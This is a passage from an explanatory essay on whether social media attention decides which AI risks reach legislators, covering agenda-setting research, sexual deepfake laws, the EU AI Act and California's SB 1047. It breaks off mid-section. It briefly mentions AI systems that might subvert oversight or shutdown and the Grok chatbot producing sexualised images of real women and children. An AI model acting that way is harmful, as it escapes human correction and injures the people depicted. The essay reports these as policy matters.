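# Does social media attention decide which AI risks reach legislators?

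## How an AI risk gets onto a legislature's agenda

A group's agenda is the set of issues it is paying attention to at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process by which some issues get onto it and others do not. The group may be the public, the press or a legislature. Researchers have studied this process since the early 1970s. Communication scholars mostly asked whether heavy news coverage makes the public think an issue is important, while political scientists asked why lawmakers take up some problems and not others. Whether press or public attention affects which issues lawmakers take up falls between the two fields. Social media has given this question a new form, because voters, journalists and legislators now post on the same platforms.

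AI poses more risks than any legislature can work on at once. People use it to make fake sexual images of real people. Lawsuits have linked companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to a teenager's suicide. The data centres that run AI systems use so much electricity that state lawmakers worry about household bills. Some researchers fear that people will lose the ability to oversee the most capable systems.

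### From a post to a law

The US Congress illustrates how scarce legislative time is. Between 3 January and 31 August 2026, members introduced 6,128 measures, including 5,069 bills, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). Committees sent 518 measures to the full chambers, and 34 public bills became law. Some of those 34 were introduced in 2025, so the ratio of laws to measures introduced is only a rough guide. The *Résumé* also lists 649 measures as passed, but 215 of them were simple resolutions, which cannot become law. The National Archives' *119th Congress* list has 72 public laws for the whole 2025 session.

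A risk can "reach" a legislature at any of five steps, each of which takes more effort than the one before: a post or speech, a letter or hearing, a bill, a vote in committee or on the floor, and a law.

Posting takes little effort. According to the preprint *All the Tweets Fit to Print*, members of Congress sent about 1.5 million tweets between May 2021 and July 2023, or roughly a hundred per member each month. AI used to be a very small part of what they posted. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, compared with 4.9 million from the public.

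Letters and hearings take staff time but bind nobody. A hearing lets a committee question agencies, companies and advocates. It can also "spotlight" a bill for colleagues and the press, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), though a bill can advance without one. The number of AI hearings grew quickly after chatbots became popular. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports 18 witnesses at such hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

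Any member can introduce a bill, and some introduce bills they don't expect to pass, to show voters where they stand. Political scientists call these message bills. Getting a committee to consider a bill is harder, because a committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and its chair chooses which ones get formal attention. The decisive meeting is the markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about AI chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Only a full committee, however, can report a bill to the House.

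Many bills that clear committee go no further. At the end of August 2026, 403 measures were waiting on the Senate's calendar and 160 on the House's. Majority leaders largely decide what the House votes on, and in the Senate a contested bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Both chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Some provisions take a shortcut and become law as part of a much larger bill, as those on military and intelligence uses of AI did in the defence authorisation act for 2026.

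State legislatures move faster than Congress. The government-relations firm MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, or about one law for every eight bills, in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Stanford HAI counted 150 laws that year, though it probably missed some because it included only those whose text contains "artificial intelligence". A risk whose bills have stalled in Congress may already be covered by law in several states, so a claim that lawmakers are "ignoring" it should specify whether it means Congress or particular state legislatures.

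### Talk and action

The five steps fall into two groups. A symbolic agenda is what legislators talk about in posts, speeches, letters and hearings, which takes little effort and has no legal effect. A substantive agenda is what they commit scarce resources to: drafted bills, committee votes, floor time and enacted law. The distinction comes from Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, which used it to explain why 19 studies disagreed about whether news coverage influences politicians outside election campaigns. Almost half found a strong effect, and several found hardly any.

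They argued that much of the disagreement came from what each researcher had measured. Every study with a strong effect had used a symbolic agenda, often the topics a US president raised in speeches and press briefings. Presidents often raise topics to get into the news, so it is unsurprising that their topics track the news. Researchers who looked at legislation or spending found much weaker effects, with budgets barely responding at all.

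A citizen can start to care about a new issue without giving anything up, but a politician has to move time, staff and money away from something else, usually against the wishes of colleagues. The press and public also soon move on, so a politician who wants credit for responding has to act at once, and few can produce a law that quickly. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expected politicians mostly to do nothing or to make a quick symbolic gesture. Slow substantive action is possible, but fast substantive action is rare, and slow symbolic action is rarer still because a late gesture earns no credit.

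A finding about what politicians say may therefore not hold for what they do. Attention could even prompt more statements but make legislation less likely, because if a statement of concern is enough to reassure voters, the politician has less reason to do the harder work of writing a law. Likewise, a study that finds no effect on budgets cannot rule out a large effect on speeches.

Still, talk and action are connected. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) treat members' tweets as an "expressed" agenda. They justify studying it by quoting the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner: "policy actions cannot be taken unless attention is directed at the matter". On this account, attention is necessary for a law but not sufficient. More attention doesn't always help, either. In *Media, political agendas and public policy*, a review of later research, van Aelst (2014)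 cites interviews in which American policymakers said intense coverage forced them to make decisions before they were ready. He also cites work on Congress in which more coverage sometimes slowed lawmaking by hardening conflicts.

The 2006 argument should be extended with caution. Walgrave and Van Aelst called it a preliminary theory and based it on newspapers and television, mostly in the United States. More than thirty further studies followed between 2005 and 2015, by the count in *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*. Part of the reasoning carries over easily to social media. Politicians respond to coverage largely because they take it as a sign, accurate or not, of what voters care about, and a busy feed can serve the same purpose. Whether the gap between talk and action is as wide for social media is an empirical question.

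### What makes a risk easy to pass on

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Concern about AI can therefore grow while AI's salience falls, if concern about prices grows faster. Pollsters measure the public's priorities by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Researchers measure politicians' priorities by looking at what politicians say and do.

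Shareable harms become salient more easily than diffuse risks. A shareable harm has an identifiable victim, an image or a simple story that people readily pass on, while a diffuse risk is spread over many people, lies in the future or is hard to picture without technical knowledge. This difference predates social media. Walgrave and Van Aelst give the example of a big factory's sudden closure, which makes a better news story than a general rise in unemployment, even if the rise affects many more people.

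When an issue is technically complex and the public cares little about it, officials and industry tend to settle it among themselves. Schiff, borrowing an older term, calls this "board room politics".

The most diffuse AI risk here is loss of oversight, in which humans can no longer reliably see, correct or stop what AI systems do. Most writers call it "loss of control" but disagree on what that covers. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions in use. Some stress control and others oversight, and some cover only systems more intelligent than humans. Some hold that people would have no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of recovery.

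Lawmakers have added their own broad definition. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. The bill would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven parts, any one of which is enough. One is that a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Another is that it behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a customer-service chatbot that offers a refund it should not. Stix and colleagues worry about such loose definitions, warning that if people raise the alarm over minor failures, others may come to see the whole threat as remote and speculative.

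The table sets this risk beside three others. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Risk | How shareable | How technical |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people) | High: a victim and an image | Low: anyone can see the harm |
| Chatbot harm to children | High: a child, a family, a record of the chat | Low to medium: the harm is plain, its cause in the chatbot's design less so |
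| Data-centre electricity costs | Medium: a familiar bill, but no single victim | Medium: blaming a data centre for it takes some knowledge of how utilities set rates |
| Loss of oversight | Low, unless a striking incident occurs | High: even specialists disagree about what counts |

All four risks have led to laws somewhere in the United States. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted more than 100 state bills and 14 state laws on companion chatbots in the first half of the year, along with 28 on data centres, several of them meant to protect electricity customers. Rules for developers of the most advanced models, which come closest to addressing loss of oversight,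 were moving slowly. California and New York had passed such laws in 2025, and in July 2026 Brennen expected only Illinois to join them soon.

Those numbers do not establish that legislators favour the AI risks that spread most easily on social media. President Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws made exceptions for child safety and data centres, so it was safer for state legislators to act on those subjects, but Brennen thinks both would have drawn attention anyway. Voters also learn about high electricity prices from their own bills, without social media. And California enacted its law on advanced models two weeks before its law on companion chatbots.

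How a message spreads matters as well as what it is about. Mass amplification is the spread of a message through many ordinary users, as when parents pass on a video about a chatbot. Elite amplification is its spread through people with standing or access, such as researchers, executives, journalists and politicians. The two often mix, since a researcher's warning can go on to reach millions. Among ordinary users, Barberá and colleagues distinguish the general public, people who follow politics closely and a party's own supporters, because legislators have a different reason to listen to each. The general public includes the voters in the middle who can swing an election, people who follow politics closely may influence others, and supporters help decide who gets nominated.

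### Four questions and three views

The question of whether social media attention decides which AI risks reach legislators combines four separate questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the other three.

To test whether online attention comes before legislators' attention, researchers use lead-lag analysis, a statistical test of whether changes in one group's attention regularly come before changes in another's. Even if online attention does come first, that doesn't show that it decides what legislators pay attention to. Barberá and colleagues describe their results as descriptive, not causal, because something they did not observe could be influencing both groups. For example, the public and Congress could both be reacting to a news event, with the public reacting faster.

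A million reposts and one call from a respected scientist may both bring an AI risk to a senator's attention, but they may not have the same effect.

Attention to one AI risk may reduce the attention legislators give to another, an effect called crowding out. This is plausible because floor time is limited, but it is not inevitable, since separate committees can work on different AI risks in the same week.

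Does attention turn into law? Here the gap between symbolic and substantive agendas matters most.

One of three competing views is that legislators follow online attention. On this view, ordinary users draw attention to a risk by sharing posts about it, and legislators who want to be re-elected respond. This favours harms that are easy to share over diffuse risks.

Another view is that experts, companies, advocacy groups and committee chairs decide which risks become bills and laws, and that online attention at most gives them material for arguments they were already making.

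The remaining view is that events and institutions determine which AI risks reach legislators. On this view, a risk gets onto the agenda when a sudden, visible event (a focusing event) draws attention to it, or when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness briefly coincide (a policy window). The legislature's own rules determine how far it goes.

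## The view that online attention leads and legislators follow

The argument for this view has four steps. A post about an AI harm spreads. Journalists report on it, and the story reaches people who never saw the post. Congressional staff notice the coverage, or comments on their office's page, and tell the member they work for. The member wants to be re-elected and sees an easy way to respond, with a statement, a letter to the company or a short bill.

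This chain only requires that users be upset enough to share the post and that the member believe some of them are voters. Nobody in it needs to understand AI. The victims don't need a lobbyist either, so the view can explain why Congress would act on a harm that no organised group has raised.

If the view is right, bills should follow soon after bursts of posts, and harms that never go viral should produce fewer bills. But the view depends on all four steps, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

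### What people pass on

The best-known evidence on why political posts spread comes from Twitter, now X. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted each tweet's moral-emotional words, which are words such as "hate" that appear on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets (19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change), after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. These increases multiply, so three such words would predict about 73% more retweets. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent effects.

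A large percentage increase in retweets can still mean few extra readers, since around 70% of the tweets got none. Sadness was associated with roughly a quarter fewer retweets, so grief over a child's death would not by itself make a post about a chatbot spread. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people who shared the author's politics than among others. A legislator could therefore see a great deal of outrage that comes almost entirely from one party's supporters.

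Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results with the original data, then tested six other collections of tweets on subjects such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Mueller investigation. The pattern appeared in two. When they added the original study's controls, which they could do only for those two, it remained in one.

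As a deliberately absurd test, they then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In five of the six collections, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words. Since these letters presumably don't cause people to share tweets, a correlation of this kind in a very large dataset is weak evidence that moral-emotional words do.

Two of the original researchers and their colleagues later analysed a larger set of 849,266 messages, using methods fixed in advance, and found 15% more sharing for each moral-emotional word (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*). They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and estimated an increase of about 12%, with a margin of uncertainty from 6% to 19%. The pooled result answers the complaint that the pattern does not generalise, but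 it does not by itself show that the wording causes the sharing. Experiments in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) point to a causal effect, although they measured people's intention to share a message, not actual reposts.

A third group has reported far larger effects, which are harder to trust. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used a language model instead of word lists to detect moral content in the nine collections of tweets from the 2017 and 2021 studies. They found a significant effect in seven, and in several of them it more than doubled or tripled the expected number of retweets. But they measured moral language in general, after setting moral-emotional words aside, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The language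 model also agreed with human readers only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% against 68% to 70%), which is a small improvement to produce such a large change. Cheng, Rice and colleagues describe the project as work in progress.

The effect is probably real but smaller than first reported, and it seems to depend on the subject. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. In posts about misconduct by police officers or other front-line officials, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts. For education policy, where people tend to blame the system, the increase was only 4%. This resembles the difference between shareable harms and diffuse risks, since outrage spreads further when there is a person to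 blame.

For gender-based violence, however, moral-emotional words were associated with 16% fewer reposts, although words expressing fear were associated with more. Sexual deepfakes, which seem to be the most shareable AI harm, are a form of gender-based violence, the only category in which moral outrage was not associated with more reposts. This result may not hold on American platforms, because China's government restricts posts on Weibo and the category contained only 17 events. Still, it is a reason not to assume that outrage will make a harm go viral.

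None of these topics was AI. Even when a post about AI spreads, the number of shares is a poor guide to what voters want. In *Psychology of virality*, a review of research on why information spreads, Rathje and Van Bavel point out that people often dislike the most widely shared content.

### What reaches a congressional office

*#SocialCongress 2015* (2015) reports how 116 congressional staff members answered questions about social media in the summer of 2014. The survey was run by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Asked how many similar comments on a post would get an office's attention, 35% of staff said fewer than ten and another 45% said between ten and thirty. The comments had to arrive soon after the office posted, because staff became less likely to read them as time passed.

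If thirty comments are enough to get an issue noticed, it does not have to go viral. An advocacy group could manage it with thirty members who comment promptly. A post with a million shares should also have no trouble, but these numbers support the view less than they first appear to.

Getting noticed is also different from having influence. In another survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, staff rated how much different kinds of contact would sway an undecided member. About half thought comments on the office's social media pages would have at least some influence, according to *How to Hug a Porcupine*, the foundation's training slides for advocates. About the same share said this of form letters, and 94% said it of in-person visits from constituents.

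A different question produced a much higher figure for social media. Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper (2017), in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, report that 78% of staff in the 2014 survey expected some or a lot of influence from posts by "multiple constituents affiliated with a specific group or cause". From that wording, staff knew that the people posting lived in the district and had an organisation behind them. But only 36% of staff agreed that most real posts gave them enough information to tell whether the author was a constituent. Constituents are especially hard to identify when people all over the world share a viral post about AI.

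These surveys have serious limits. The 2014 sample was small, and 83% worked in the House, so it included only about twenty Senate staff. The questions concerned comments on an office's own page, not a surge of posts elsewhere on the platform. Staff described what they thought would influence a hypothetical undecided member, and few people who work for an elected official would say that constituents don't matter. The sponsors included VoterVoice, which sells software for contacting legislators. The answers are also more than a decade old, and X in 2026 differs from Twitter in 2014.

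Offices may have even less time to read comments now. In written testimony to the House of Representatives, Neblo (2025) said that constituents' messages regularly overwhelm congressional staff. Staff then have to choose which ones to read closely, and the number of messages is only one basis for choosing.

Fitch and his co-authors give an example of how this can work. In 2015, as the House prepared to vote on a budget that threatened food aid, a senior manager at a food bank asked her Twitter followers to contact their representative. Within hours, an annoyed member of the representative's staff telephoned her. Before another budget vote some months later, the staff contacted her first, because they now regarded her as an expert on hunger.

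A single tweet got a legislator's attention, as this view predicts. But the manager ran part of a local institution and already knew the staff member who called, and she gained a place in the office's private consultations. The foundation withheld the names of everyone involved, so outsiders cannot check the story. If the story is accurate, it fits this view and the view that insiders decide which risks reach legislators about equally well.

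### Press coverage can start the online discussion

Journalists look for stories on social media. News coverage also influences social media, and the evidence for this is unusually strong because it comes from a randomised experiment on real news outlets.

For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each run, the researchers chose one of eleven broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. AI was not among them. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within that area and prepared articles about it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the outlets would publish in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared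 the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

The result is convincing because the week was chosen at random, so the timing had nothing to do with public interest. Normally an editor runs a story because people are already interested in it, so nobody can tell whether the coverage caused the discussion or the other way round.

On the first day after publication, posts in the whole policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, about 10% of a normal week's volume. People usually quote the increase as 62.7%, which compares the week's additional posts with a single normal day's volume. The effect had faded to roughly zero by the sixth day. More people posted, so the increase did not come only from the same users posting more often. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles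 took.

A few small outlets can therefore start a national discussion online. King and his co-authors argue that public expression has a powerful effect on governments, but they did not measure what any legislator said or did, so their result cannot show that online discussion influences Congress.

News coverage complicates the evidence that people cite for the online-attention view. Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation of an AI harm on Monday, posts about the harm surge on Tuesday, and a senator announces a bill on Friday. The investigation may have prompted both the posts and the bill. The posts might still have helped the investigation lead to the bill, or they might have made no difference.

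In later experiments, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and varied the content of articles on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. The articles had large effects on what readers knew but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. Coverage of an AI risk may therefore lead to a surge in posts without changing what people want the government to do about it.

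### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes fit this view better than any other AI risk. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views before the company removed it. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name, and the White House press secretary called on Congress to act. Within a week, on 30 January, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Its lead sponsor, Richard Durbin, cited the Swift images. The Senate passed the bill without objection in July.

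Something similar happened two years later. Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would alter photographs of real women to show them in little or no clothing. Some of the photographs were of children. Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. On 13 January the US Senate passed a new version of the DEFIANCE Act, again without objection.

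The European Union went further by banning AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. EU lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok scandal, the text contained no such ban. Lawmakers added it during the negotiations that followed. The ban is the best single piece of evidence for the view because it was added after the scandal and is now binding law.

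All of these cases are hard to interpret, however. Most AI harms happen away from where people discuss them, but sexual deepfakes spread on social media itself, so every repost of a fake image adds to both the attention and the harm. Legislators who acted after the Grok scandal may have been responding to online attention or to a sudden and very large increase in the number of victims. For this risk the two rise together, so their timing cannot show which one prompted legislators to act.

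### What was already under way

Legislators were working on sexual deepfakes well before January 2024. In 2019 Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fake ones, and California gave victims a right to sue. By the end of 2023, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Minnesota, New York and Texas had also passed laws on them. In Congress, Senator Ben Sasse introduced a general bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, and Representative Joseph Morelle introduced one on intimate images in May 2023. Britain's Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, became law in October 2023. The European Commission had proposed making them a crime across the EU in March 2022, in a directive on violence against women.

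Congress created a right to sue over real intimate images in 2022, and the DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to fake ones. This earlier law helps explain how four senators could produce the bill within days.

A defender of the view can reply that the early laws also followed online attention. Sexual deepfakes first became widely known in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted fake videos of actresses and the technology site Motherboard reported on them. This is a fair point, but it again leaves open whether legislators were reacting to the posts or to the reporting. Either way, sexual deepfakes were already on legislators' agenda before the Swift images, which at most moved the issue up and gave senators a good moment to introduce a bill.

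The Take It Down Act, the federal law that passed, is less closely connected to the Swift images than the DEFIANCE Act is. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. The victims who campaigned for it were teenage girls, including Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey, whose schoolmates had made fake nude images of them in 2023. Berry's family had struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove the images, and according to Cruz, the company did so only after his office stepped in. In this case, a family's direct contact with a senator's office did much to bring the problem to legislators' attention, a role the chain assigns to a viral post.

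The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act before that Congress ended, and passed it again in February 2025. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. By then the Swift images were almost sixteen months old, and the burst of online attention had long passed. The bill had an unusual advocate in Melania Trump, who had made it a priority and went to the Capitol to lobby for it, as Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) recounts.

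The Take It Down Act had other advantages, including sympathetic victims, many of them children, and support from both parties. The large platforms that would have to remove the images, including Meta, Google and Snap, endorsed it. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that a 48-hour deadline would push platforms into removing lawful material, but they had little support in Congress. The lack of opposition also saved floor time, because the Senate can pass a bill in moments by unanimous consent if no senator objects. The Senate passed both the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act that way.

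The DEFIANCE Act's history in the House is a reason not to give attention too much credit. In 2024 the abuse it addressed had a very famous victim, the bill had sponsors from both parties, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. The House never voted on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The NO FAKES Act is another useful comparison because it also concerns deepfakes of real people and followed a viral episode. In April 2023, a song with AI-generated imitations of Drake and The Weeknd drew millions of plays online. That October, senators from both parties published a draft bill against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. According to Tech Times, the version they introduced on 20 May 2026 was the bill's fourth iteration, and the Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on it for 18 June. More than two and a half years after the draft,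 the bill had still not cleared its first committee, whereas the Take It Down Act had gone from introduction to law in eleven months.

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim complains. The NO FAKES Act would go much further, giving every person a new federal property right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. Heirs could hold the right for up to 70 years after the person's death, and a platform that failed to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Platforms would have to monitor for such copies as well as respond to complaints. A bill this broad gives lawyers, platforms and rights holders much more to argue about, even when nearly everyone agrees there is a problem.

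Comparing two bills does not isolate the effect of online attention, partly because fake nudes of schoolgirls provoke a stronger reaction than a fake song does. Still, the NO FAKES Act did not move quickly through Congress despite viral episodes and support from both parties. The Take It Down Act was narrower and had almost no organised opposition, which explains its speed better than online attention does.

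## The view that insiders, experts and organised interests decide

On the insider view, the people who can explain technical risks to legislators decide which of those risks become bills, whether or not the public is paying attention. Sexual deepfakes need little explanation, but a legislator who hears that an AI system might escape its developer's control needs someone to explain how that could happen, how a developer would test for it and what a law could reasonably require.

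First, a researcher or someone from an AI company persuades a legislator in conversation that a risk is real. An advocacy group then helps draft a bill. Companies and trade associations bargain over the text or try to block the bill, and a few officeholders, such as committee chairs and governors, decide the outcome. A popular social media post could help at any of these stages, but none of them requires one.

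If this view is right, bills on technical risks should appear before many people are discussing those risks. The text of the bills should stay close to what experts recommend and companies will tolerate, and the bills should fail when people with better access to legislators object.

### Board room politics and quiet politics

In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by their salience and their complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge each requires. The combinations give four patterns of politics, each with its own typical participants.

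| | Simple issue | Complex issue |
|---|---|---|
| Public cares a lot | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
| Public cares little | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

In board room politics, officials and industry settle issues that voters ignore and only specialists understand. Politicians have little reason to get involved, because working on these issues wins few votes and specialists are hard to contradict. Schiff warns that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. His data only partly fit this pattern, because the public's tweets about AI tended to come before those of members of Congress.

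Sexual deepfakes are a "hearing room" issue, one that politicians and citizens' groups can argue about without much technical help. Loss of oversight is a "board room" issue because it is hard to understand and the public pays it little attention. If a frightening incident made the public care, it would become an "operating room" issue. More politicians would get involved, but they would still need experts to tell them what to do.

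Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, reached a similar conclusion. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that matters greatly to managers but holds little interest for most other people. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper attributes the managers' success more to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than to campaign donations.

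Experts also have influence because governments defer to them. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how governments hand technical questions to expert committees, whose members often work for companies or owe their appointments to them. When the public isn't watching, nobody challenges this arrangement unless businesses disagree. A group with less money can still win by drawing media coverage to the issue, but the public can follow only a few issues at a time.

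Evidence on American lobbying supports the same conclusion. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite American business are often issues voters also care about, so a powerful lobby can lose often on them and still do well on obscure ones.

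These theories fit AI less neatly because its insiders disagree. Culpepper's managers mostly wanted the same thing, whereas AI companies are divided over regulation, and some of the scientists who warn about loss of oversight work for those companies. A legislator inclined to defer to experts can find eminent ones on either side. The theories therefore predict that insiders will decide which risks reach legislators, but not which insiders will prevail.

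### The letters, hearings and forums of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

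On 16 May, between the two letters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified in July. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation centred on a licensing body.

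ChatGPT had been famous for months, and news organisations around the world covered both letters. But the coverage was due in large part to who had signed them, which makes it a case of elite amplification. The senators then heard from some of the signatories, and their framework included the licensing that Altman had proposed.

Next, from September to December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine "insight forums" on AI and excluded the press and public. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. One of the last two dealt with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and "doomsday scenarios".

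The forums produced a "roadmap" in May 2024 that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to Senate committees. Experts and executives, who had about as much access as anyone could have, had put loss of oversight on the symbolic agenda within months, but it went no further, and that Congress ended without passing a law on it.

Members of Congress still describe lawmaking on AI as a matter of bringing organised groups together. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft the same day and pointed out that many of the civil society, industry and labour organisations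 it had consulted agreed. Opponents of the override included the AFL-CIO union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said that passing a bill meant getting "groups and members of Congress and organizations" to support it. But the article attributes the rush of proposals to growing public anxiety about AI.

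### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Union did pass a law, the AI Act, and officials began work on its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and others argued that this was a serious gap. In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed duties for the developers of general-purpose systems. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed a common position that included such duties.

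Public attention can't explain how the issue got into the negotiations, but ChatGPT's success made it much more prominent. In 2023 the European Parliament added stricter requirements for the models underlying such products. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Two promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

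Under the compromise negotiators reached in December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models have some duties, mostly to provide documentation, but the strictest rules apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

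The Commission also appointed independent experts, Bengio among them, to draft a code of practice on how developers can comply. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. The finished code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This is the clearest case of insider influence leading to binding law on loss of oversight, though well-connected companies narrowed the rules without managing to remove them.

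### SB 1047 in the order it happened

Many insiders in these debates also have large online followings, so their posts may have mattered more than their access to legislators. The fight over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, is a good test because much of it took place on X and people on both sides have said when it began.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have had to test them for the potential to cause catastrophic harm and be able to shut them down. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted the bill's warning of new threats from AI "not properly subject to human controls".

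The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalls that people who worked at AI companies or had founded start-ups asked to talk to him about safety. The bill grew out of his conversations with them at a series of dinners and salons. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out what to say in the car on the way to his office, and months later she heard that he had taken it to heart.

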